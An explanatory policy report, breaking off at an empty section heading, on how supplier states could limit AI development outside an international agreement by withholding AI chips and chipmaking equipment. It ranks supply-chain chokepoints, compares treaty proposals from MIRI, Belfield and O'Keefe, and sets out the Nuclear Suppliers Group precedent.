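# Limiting AI in States Outside an Agreement by Controlling Chips and Chipmaking Equipment

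## Which steps in making an AI chip can a few suppliers withhold?

An international agreement to limit advanced AI would bind only the states that join it (Parties). A state that stays outside (a non-party) would remain legally free to build any system it could, but it might depend on Parties for the hardware. Advanced AI runs on large numbers of AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic that AI models use, such as the H100 from the American firm Nvidia. The firms that make these chips and the machines used to manufacture them are based in a handful of economies. A supplier state is one whose firms make something that others cannot readily replace. If the supplier states join the agreement, they can limit a non-party by refusing to sell to it. This is called supplier control, and it does not require the non-party's consent.

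Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the international agreements proposed so far rely largely on controlling hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because so few firms make the chips. But some steps in the supply chain have far fewer suppliers than others, and a refusal to sell is effective only where the buyer has no alternative supplier.

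Much also depends on whether China, which has a large chip industry, joins the agreement. If it does, most of the states left outside will have no advanced chipmaking. If it doesn't, the states outside will include the one best able to replace what others withhold.

### Computing power and how to count it

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, using arithmetic on huge amounts of data. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractions. A trained model also needs arithmetic for every answer it gives, so a state needs chips to use AI as well as to build it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI chips, calls computing capacity "a critical ingredient for AI development, training, and deployment" in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

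The number of chips a developer has determines how long a large training run takes. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month with 100,000 H100s, almost ten months with 10,000, and more than two and a half years with 3,000. A state with few chips can still work on AI, but it does the largest runs late or not at all. If its stock stays fixed, it also falls further behind as others add chips. Epoch AI estimates that the new computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

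To control chips, a government needs a way to tell a powerful one from a weak one. US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP: trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100 that is

989 × 16 = 15,824.

The score is multiplied by bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. With 8-bit numbers the H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same score apart from rounding. Without the multiplier, a chip's score would depend on which number format its maker chose to quote.

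Dividing any chip's TPP by 15,824 gives its power in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of 4,992, so it counts as 0.32 of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, the source of many figures in this debate, compares chips by their 8-bit speed instead, which in most cases gives the same result.

Both measures come from specifications on paper and leave out memory, so they can mislead. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under US limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 15% of the H100's, but Epoch AI's sales data put its price at about $12,000, nearly half the H100's $25,000. Buyers most likely paid this much because the H20 kept its fast memory, which matters a lot when a chip runs a model to answer questions. Treaty limits based on TPP alone would not account for memory.

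### From design software to patterned wafer

The first step in making an AI chip is design, which is concentrated in the United States. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total covered by Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped 976,000, AMD and Amazon a little over 220,000 each, and China's Huawei 132,000. But several firms can design AI chips, and a design is only information. A newcomer depends less on any particular supplier than on having skilled engineers and a few years to do the work.

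Those engineers use design software to lay out billions of transistors and check that the chip will work. MacroPolo lists two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, as the main sellers. Chinese firms hold 3% of the market for design software and reusable circuit designs, and 6% of chip design, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025). A substitute is hard to write because it must accurately model a particular factory's process, and the factory and the software firm develop that model together over years. But software is easier to copy than a machine, and a customer who already has it doesn't immediately lose it when sales stop.

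Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The largest wafer makers are Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan, but there are others in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, so withholding wafers would require many states to agree. A chip factory, or fab, then builds the circuit on the wafer layer by layer. Machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the parts the pattern leaves uncovered, and inspect the result. An advanced chip takes hundreds of these steps on dozens of types of machine, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Washington think tank IAPS. The machines account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab.

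Five firms dominate the chipmaking equipment market, which was worth $136.2 billion in 2025. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML of the Netherlands first, with $27.5 billion, ahead of Applied Materials and Lam Research (both American), Tokyo Electron (Japanese) and KLA (American). ASML makes the printing machines, and KLA is best known for inspection. The other three compete in etching and deposition, so a buyer refused in the United States could turn to Japan unless both countries refused. Even then, etching and deposition tools are the ones an outsider has the best chance of building itself, because they include many separate machine types of varying difficulty.

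### Why EUV is different from the older machines

Lithography, the printing step, is another matter. Two kinds of machine print the fine layers of advanced chips. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a film of water between lens and wafer. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) uses light of 13.5 nanometres. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

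k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k depends on the process, with about 0.3 being close to the practical limit. Immersion DUV has an aperture of 1.35, which gives 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 43 nanometres. For a standard EUV machine the sum is 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or about 12. (Names like "5-nanometre process" are trade labels for a generation of technology and do not match any measured width.)

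A fab without EUV can still make fine features by splitting one dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them in turn, each in the gaps left by the last. Two printings roughly halve the spacing, and four cut it to about a quarter, from 43 nanometres to 11. But each printing needs its own coating, exposure and etch, and must line up with the others to within a few nanometres.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has 20 fine layers and each printing ruins 1% of the chips. If the fab prints each layer once, 0.99^20 of the chips survive, or 82%. If it prints each layer three times, 0.99^60 survive, or 55%. Each machine also finishes only a third as many wafers because it makes three passes per layer, so it produces about 22% as many good chips. Real losses vary by layer, and a determined state can make up some of the difference by running more DUV machines, which are far cheaper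 than EUV ones. According to IAPS, older machines can in practice make AI chips, but fewer and worse ones.

ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines. It also has about 83% of the overall lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The machines are hard to build. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so each machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors, and it makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. IAPS puts the price of one machine at up to nearly $400 million, and says that bringing the technology to market took €6 billion and 17 years of research. A latecomer would know that EUV lithography is possible, which ASML did not know when it started, but it would also have to replace ASML's own suppliers, such as the German firm Zeiss, which makes the mirrors.

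Immersion DUV machines have two makers, ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan. ASML held roughly 90% of the market in early 2025 and Nikon held the rest, according to *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion* (van Gerven, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nikon plans to undercut ASML on price* reports that ASML shipped 131 immersion machines and 48 EUV machines in 2025. Nikon sold no immersion machines in its 2026 fiscal year, according to *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (van Gerven, 2026), but it plans a cheaper prototype, compatible with ASML's systems, by 2027. Withholding immersion DUV would therefore require Japan's cooperation as well as the Netherlands'. Every advanced fab needs these machines, because even chips made with EUV have most of their layers printed with DUV.

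A supplier keeps some influence after it sells a chipmaking machine, because mirrors and light sources wear out, alignment drifts, and the supplier's engineers keep the machine running. ASML (2026) reported €2.76 billion in sales to owners of existing machines in the second quarter of 2026, out of €9.33 billion in total sales. That 30% includes upgrades as well as repairs, so it overstates how much maintenance customers must buy. But a state that owns the machines would still lose output over time if the supplier stopped sending parts and engineers. How much and how fast would depend on the state's stock of spare parts and on what its own engineers have learnt about maintaining the machines.

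### Logic, memory and packaging

Making advanced chips also takes a company that can run these tools well. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC of Taiwan, which makes chips to other firms' designs, has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic, the part of an AI chip that does the calculating. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking is lower, though it reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and SMIC of China 5.4% in the same count, according to 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, published by the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Their similar shares are a poor guide to their ability to make AI chips, because the count includes cheap chips from old production lines and SMIC, unlike Samsung, has no EUV machines.

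Most AI chips have come from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants run, according to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It. Newer chips are moving to the 3-nanometre process. To replace TSMC, a state would need the chipmaking machines and then years to tune hundreds of manufacturing steps until most chips on a wafer work. Samsung has had the machines for years and is still far behind TSMC.

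The logic part is of little use by itself, because it can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, solves this by stacking memory chips and wiring them together vertically, so that data moves along thousands of short paths at once. Three firms make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of sales, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have passed SK Hynix. The broker Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung's HBM sales in the third quarter were $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's were $7.6 billion, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. This hardly matters for supplier control, since both firms are in South Korea.

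A newcomer to HBM must first make good ordinary memory and then learn to stack it reliably, because one bad layer can spoil the rest. China's CXMT has taken the first step. Counterpoint Research puts its share of ordinary memory at 10%, up from 4% a year earlier. CXMT does not appear among the HBM makers.

The last difficult step joins the logic to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the logic sits next to the HBM stacks on a thin slice of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections. TSMC does this work for nearly all leading AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of similar scale or quality. Normally, a fab finishes the logic about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packaging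 happens about eight weeks before it ships.

Packaging and memory have also been the main bottlenecks in the supply chain. CoWoS packaging ran short in late 2024 and early 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck during 2025, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including their EUV machines. Memory makers therefore depend on ASML too, and a state that could not get EUV machines would be at a disadvantage in both memory and logic.

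After packaging, other firms mount the finished chips on boards and build them into servers with power supplies, cooling and network links. Large server makers include Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro of the United States. Many other companies could do this work, and a state that had the chips could learn it fairly quickly, so server makers matter to an agreement mainly because they handle the chips.

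### Which steps are hardest to replace

How useful a step is for supplier control depends on how few firms can supply it and how long an outsider would take to replace them. Packaging is the clearest example of a step with few suppliers that may still be relatively quick to replace. TSMC's CoWoS packaging has almost as few suppliers as EUV lithography. But TSMC raised CoWoS capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to the analysts' figures that Epoch AI uses (TSMC publishes none). No one could expand EUV production that quickly. Packaging also works at much coarser dimensions than the logic it joins, and IAPS counts packaging and testing among the simpler areas where China has already caught up. The IAPS assessment covers packaging in general, so it doesn't prove that China can match CoWoS, but it suggests that the lead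 in advanced packaging is shorter than TSMC's share implies.

Immersion DUV is old technology with two makers, but no state has found a way around it, so the table ranks it third. The ranking is a judgement, and the middle places are the most open to dispute.

| Rank | Step | States that would have to refuse | Main obstacle to a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EUV lithography | Netherlands | One maker, with 17 years of development behind it |
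| 2 | Advanced logic | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Needs EUV or repeated printing, then years of tuning |
| 3 | Immersion DUV | Netherlands, Japan | Precision optics; many machines already sold |
| 4 | HBM | South Korea, United States | Good ordinary memory first, then stacking |
| 5 | Advanced packaging | Taiwan, then South Korea and United States | Scale and yield more than basic know-how |
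| 6 | Etching, deposition, inspection | United States, Japan | Many different machines, some much easier than others |
| 7 | Design software | United States, Germany | Close work with each fab; copies are hard to recall |
| 8 | Chip design | United States | Skilled engineers |
| 9 | Wafers and server assembly | Many | Little, given time |

HBM and packaging also matter, despite their middling rank, because they are used mainly for AI chips. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. The rest of the logic went into phones, computers and network equipment. A supplier that withheld HBM from a non-party would therefore affect little besides AI, whereas one that closed its advanced fabs to that state's firms would also cut off their phone chips. The fabs could in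 principle refuse only orders for AI chips, which the treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It argue are easy to recognise by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

No single state can withhold everything in the table. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park 2026) argues that the United States needs Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to slow China down much. An agreement would need the same states and Taiwan. China is strongest mostly in steps near the bottom of the ranking. Evertiq puts its share at 30% of the world's assembly and testing and 24% of all wafer fabrication, old and new. An agreement that included China would gain some influence over those steps, where other suppliers are easiest to find. If China stayed out, nobody could deny it those steps, so the pressure would have to come from the top four or five rows.

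## How would an AI agreement use suppliers to limit states outside it?

The most detailed plan for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Parties would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese firm DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and would move almost all their AI chips into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist, but their draft is useful because it turns the general idea of refusing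 to sell into rules about particular goods and buyers.

### What Parties could sell, and to whom

Under Article I, only Parties may own AI chips, or the means of making them, where these could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Article VI applies this principle through trade rules. A Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert staff, would authorise and track sales. It would sit under an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

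| Good | Sale to a Party | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and machines for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation |

A presumption of denial is slightly weaker than a ban, because officials refuse by default but can make an exception if the seller persuades them.

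The agreement would restrict sales of chipmaking machines even between Parties. ASML, for example, could not ship an EUV machine to a fab in Japan or Arizona until the United States and China had both agreed. This is because a fab can make chips for many years, whereas an AI chip is useful for only a few. A state might join the agreement, build a chip industry with imported machines, and then leave. The Council would therefore weigh the risk that the buyer would divert the machines or withdraw.

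Under Article XV, a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and use that time to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines out of the country, or disable them permanently, under supervision. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. Refusing to supply a machine is much easier than recovering one from a government that has decided to keep it.

The Netherlands, ASML's home country, would have no vote on these sales unless the Council expanded. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the same text published online by If Anyone Builds It, had a 15-member council that took most decisions by majority. Replacing that council with vetoes for the United States and China probably makes the treaty easier for those two countries to sign, but the other supplier states would have to hand them control of their exports.

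The definition of chipmaking machines covers lithography, etching, deposition, inspection, testing and advanced packaging, so it includes machines that several companies make as well as those that only ASML sells. It does not list design software, spare parts or maintenance visits, which a non-party that already owned machines would need. An annex would have to complete the list.

The rule on other advanced chips covers anything made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, including the processors in phones and laptops. It is probably this broad because no clear line separates AI chips from the rest. Under a narrower rule, a non-party could buy gaming processors in bulk and use them for AI. But the rule would also give control over much of a non-party's electronics trade to a body whose decisions Washington and Beijing can each veto.

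All of this depends on knowing where chips go after they leave the factory. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the production of its logic and memory through packaging and sale to its installation in a declared facility. Production would stop at any plant where they could not do this, and the Council could cap the number of AI chips made each year. Today's US export controls have no equivalent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that those controls rely on being able to check end users, detect diversion and limit cloud access, but do not provide the means to do so. If tracking proved impossible, the fallback Scher and colleagues describe is to ban the production of new AI chips altogether, which would also mean losing any benefits those chips would have brought.

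### Taiwan and rented chips

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it could hardly sign a treaty that China leads, because China claims it as a province and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan instead declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open its chip plants to inspectors. It already allows inspections of its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

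That would settle inspections but not trade. Sales of machines to TSMC would face a presumption of denial if the treaty treated Taiwan as a non-party, and would need the Council's consensus if it treated Taiwan as a Party. China could block new machines for TSMC either way, and Taiwan would surely want protection against that before agreeing to anything.

Under the draft, a firm in a non-party state could still rent chips in a Party's data centre over a network. Scher and colleagues accept this because inspectors would monitor those chips and could stop any prohibited training. They add that, if necessary, Parties could ban non-parties from renting chips or even from using AI models online.

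A recent case suggests that a ban on using models would be awkward to apply. In 2026 the US government told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the company could not quickly identify which users were foreign, especially those working legally in the United States, so it switched the models off for everyone. A treaty could instead restrict access by users' location. Companies can estimate this from internet addresses, but users can disguise those.

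### Why 16 chips could stay unmonitored

Parties would not have to monitor every chip. Under Article V, a group of chips with no more computing power than 16 H100s could stay outside the declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the exemption covers nearly all hobbyists and many small laboratories. It is meant to be too small for a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, for which an H100's top speed is about 1,979 trillion operations a second, and suppose that the user gets half of that in practice:

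16 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years.

A run of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval and monitoring, would take about a week on the same chips. Both runs would take twice as long with 16-bit numbers.

The group's total memory, like its computing power, may not exceed that of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. The earlier web version had no memory limit. The computing power limit alone would allow 106 of Nvidia's H20s, but each H20 has at least 96 gigabytes of memory, so the memory limit allows only 13.

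Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make it harder to split a training run among several small sites. Ten sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if they worked together perfectly. The draft forbids Parties to link sites in this way, but small sites are hard to find. In April 2026, MIRI published a post on whether covert distributed training could undermine international restrictions.

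The 16-chip allowance applies to Parties, but the same arithmetic shows how few chips a non-party would need to exceed the limit. The table below uses the same assumptions and adds a much higher limit of 10^27 FLOP, taken from two other proposals.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
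| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days |

A hundred H100s could exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a training run of less than four months. They would cost about $3 million at 2025 prices, which almost any government could afford, so supplier control would have to stop nearly every leak of chips to prevent such a run. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, supplier control could still work after a few thousand chips had leaked. The higher limit is easier to enforce, but it also permits training runs a thousand times larger, and nobody knows at what size runs become dangerous.

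This is one reason the draft goes beyond withholding goods. It encourages but does not require Parties to gather intelligence on non-parties. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII permits sanctions, then sabotage, and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

### Selling chips in return for safeguards

Other plans would make access to chips depend on the buyer's conduct. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import the most advanced AI chips in large numbers only if an International AI Agency had found that it complied with the agency's safeguards. The state would have to regulate its largest training runs and keep track of its chips, but the Agreement would not ban large training runs as such. A state that did not comply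 could qualify later by fixing the problems.

Belfield would build the Agreement in four phases. In the first, suppliers would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record every transfer in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. The second phase would add a chain of custody, which would make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and random audits to check the records. In the third, suppliers would build controls into the chips. These controls might check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded signal, or disable the chip unless it regularly receives a new permit. Suppliers would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last phase.

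This order makes sense because a supplier must be able to trace its chips to stop an approved buyer from passing them on. It also means the first three phases would be worth having even if governments never agreed on the fourth.

Belfield's controls are much narrower than those in the MIRI draft. They cover only the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. By an estimate Belfield helped produce, those chips are less than 1% of all chips made on processes finer than 7 nanometres. A state outside the agreement could still buy ordinary electronics freely. The controls target what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a state that attracts AI developers with lax rules, as a tax haven attracts money. Supplier states that regulate their own developers would have both commercial and safety reasons not to equip such a state.

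Belfield also lists objections. Withholding chips gives the excluded state a motive to smuggle them, to find ways of training AI with less computing power, or to build its own industry. States that import many chips but have no strict AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent the conditions. The plan could also look like one more measure against China. To this last objection, Belfield replies that the US controls of the time cut China off without offering a way to regain access, whereas the Agreement would offer one. That is a real difference, but it helps only if China believes that the United States would honour the offer.

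*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) puts more weight on what members receive. Members would make three commitments: to regulate their own most advanced AI systems, to share the benefits of safe ones, and to keep non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. To meet the third, they would control exports of chips and chipmaking machines. The controls could later expand to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy). The MIRI draft also treats limits on remote access as a possible extension. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced hardware and software.

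Other plans give supplier control a smaller part or leave it out. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals for international AI agreements, including the MIRI draft but not Belfield's or O'Keefe's plans. Three of the eight would control exports of AI chips and two would control exports of chipmaking equipment, while seven would keep a registry of where chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten count only the MIRI draft as restricting non-parties' access to cloud computing, although its text mentions this just as a possible further step.

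Those counts are low partly because four of the eight documents deal with ways of verifying an agreement and were never meant as complete treaties. But of the four fuller proposals, only two would control exports of either chips or equipment. The other two, which set a limit of 10^27 FLOP, concentrate on what happens inside the agreement and would still need a way to deal with a state that refused to join.

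### What China's membership changes

The three plans rest on the same argument. States outside the agreement need AI chips or the machines that make them, and the few states that supply these goods are members. Access is also worth more to most governments than the freedom they would give up by joining, so the number of outsiders should shrink over time. Whether China is a member affects every step of this argument, and the plans differ on it. Scher and colleagues assume that China is inside, Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely, and O'Keefe leaves the question open.

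If China joined the agreement, states outside it would need chips and chipmaking equipment from its members. MIRI considers this case in a November 2025 post, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all belonged, no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI chips. The chips that outsiders already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

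Belfield also argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations quickly overtake them. Such obsolescence matters to a company competing for customers, but it matters less under a treaty with a fixed limit. Until they broke, a thousand H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, even if better chips existed elsewhere. If AI methods improved, the same chips could produce a more capable system. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join the agreement.

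If China stayed outside the agreement, for example, refusing to sell it chips could not hold it to the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because it already has thousands of times more chips than a training run of that size needs. Epoch AI's figures, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, attribute about 1.12 million AI chips to Chinese owners. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about a tenth of these chips four months if they were as fast as H100s, and a larger share if they were slower. Supplier control could still slow China down by limiting how many chips it added and how good they were.

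EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory have few suppliers whether or not China joins the agreement. For finished chips, the number of suppliers outside the agreement depends on whether China joins. Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 were only about 3% of the total that Voronoi counted, and Chinese buyers want more chips than Huawei can make. But a small state that wanted a thousand H100-equivalents would need less than 1% of what Huawei shipped that quarter. If China were in the agreement, such a sale would face the same presumption of denial as one by Nvidia. Otherwise, Beijing would decide, and it might have political reasons to allow the sale even while chips were short at home.

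**Are the suppliers members, and would they stay?** Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the five states whose participation is essential. The other four are US allies or partners, and Belfield attributes their cooperation with the current chip controls to those ties and to shared concern about China.

If China joined the agreement, the first of those motives would largely disappear, and the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to restrict their firms out of fear of dangerous AI itself, wherever it came from. But compliance would cost them much less, because their firms could apply to sell to China again, subject to the Council's approval, and would lose only the smaller markets that remained outside. If China stayed outside, the governments would keep their familiar motive, but the lost sales would be much larger and every supplier would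 be constantly tempted to make exceptions.

Another risk of admitting China is that it could receive advanced machines and later withdraw, leaving it in a stronger position than if it had never joined. The Council's control over machine sales guards against this, since the United States could veto each shipment. But China would have less reason to join if membership didn't let it buy better machines than it could as an outsider.

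The MIRI draft treats permission to own and make AI chips without a hostile response from other states as an incentive to join. MIRI also proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, offering technical help to poorer countries, and having founding members pay a larger share of the monitoring costs. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services. O'Keefe suggests offering members subsidised use of AI models, reserved computing capacity, or cash.

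Governments already bargain this way for other purposes. When the United States was replacing its rules on chip exports in 2025, an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers and using chips as leverage for deals with geopolitical swing states. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, favoured building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia if they accepted security measures. These proposals suggest that analysts expect states to make concessions in return for chips. But these concessions mostly serve American interests against China, and a state that is willing to guard a data centre for the United States might still refuse to give up advanced AI.

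Rewarding members with chips and model weights is also risky because, as O'Keefe warns, a state might leave the agreement and keep them. Remote access is safer because the host can cut it off immediately. But if non-parties can also rent chips, as the MIRI draft would allow at first, a state that only wants to use AI gains little by joining. Parties could make joining more attractive by giving members cheaper or larger allocations, or by closing the service to non-parties. Closing it would, however, give non-parties more reason to seek their own chips.

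Parties may have an option between selling chips to non-parties and refusing them. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips with built-in mechanisms that let the owner prove how they are being used. Parties could sell these chips to a non-party that accepted the limits on use but would not sign the treaty. The mechanisms would have to withstand a government that had physical possession of the chips and a strong incentive to defeat them. O'Keefe cautions that nobody yet knows how robust the mechanisms can be.

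Countries would have a strong reason to join the agreement if China were a member, because most of those with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, and would have no alternative. If China stayed out, they could choose between the agreement and whatever China offered. O'Keefe expects that Chips for Peace would have to compete with Chinese technological aid that came with fewer conditions. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a comment on O'Keefe's plan from a Harvard law journal, warns that excluded states could become self-sufficient in chipmaking and form a rival coalition. It recommends inviting countries that might one day make their own chips, even if they are not like-minded.

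China fits that description better than any other country, and O'Keefe concedes that if China succeeds in building an independent chip industry, the plan would be seriously weakened unless China were admitted. Whether China would join is uncertain. In a memo updated in October 2026, MIRI cites official statements to argue that China has signalled willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. The MIRI draft would require China to go much further, by accepting foreign inspectors in its data centres and an American veto over purchases of chipmaking machines.

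## What did the Nuclear Suppliers Group achieve, and how far does its model fit chips?

Governments have practised supplier control longest in nuclear trade. For about fifty years, the states that sell uranium, reactors and related equipment have coordinated what they sell and on what terms. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement borrows from this approach. A few states have stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) throughout that time, so the nuclear record is evidence about states that refuse to join a treaty, whereas today's chip export controls target a rival.

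### How the nuclear supply rules grew

The NPT took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), and its other members promise never to acquire such weapons. Article III.2 forbids members to supply any non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially made for producing or processing it, unless the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Under this rule, a state outside the treaty could still buy a reactor if it accepted inspectors there, even if it ran another reactor without inspections.

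The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not define the equipment it covered. Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. They drew up a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards, according to the Zangger Committee's own history, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). A buyer outside the treaty had to keep the goods out of any nuclear explosive programme and accept safeguards on them. It could re-export them to another state outside the treaty only if that state accepted safeguards too. Because the suppliers shared the same terms, none would lose an order by being stricter than its competitors.

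In May 1974 India, which had not signed the NPT, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier states began meeting in London the following year: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. France had not yet joined the NPT, but it was too important a supplier to leave out.

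These meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its first guidelines, published in 1978, urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, since either can produce material for a bomb. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Suppliers could therefore keep selling reactors, which most buyers wanted for electricity, while holding back the plants that mattered most for weapons.

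The group was then inactive until 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme helped to revive it. Iraq had signed the NPT, and inspectors visited its declared sites. But much of its effort had gone into buying dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, an overview by NTI, a Washington non-profit. The guidelines did not cover these goods, which Iraq used to make controlled equipment at home. In 1992 the NSG adopted a second set of guidelines, which listed 67 categories of dual-use goods. Members also agreed to tell one another when they refused a sale of these goods, and to consult the refusing government before approving a similar sale.

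Another change in 1992 matters more for an AI agreement. Members made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, so a non-nuclear-weapon state that wanted to buy anything on the trigger list had to open all its nuclear activities to the IAEA. This gave suppliers influence even over facilities the state had built on its own.

The NSG now has 48 member governments. They adopt guidelines and admit new members by consensus, but they do not vote on individual sales. Each government grants or refuses licences under its own law, and the group has no formal way to enforce its rules. National law can also lag years behind the group. In August 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) issued a rule implementing understandings the group had reached as early as 2005. The MIRI draft treaty on AI would instead give such decisions to an international body.

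### Iraq, India, Pakistan and the Khan network

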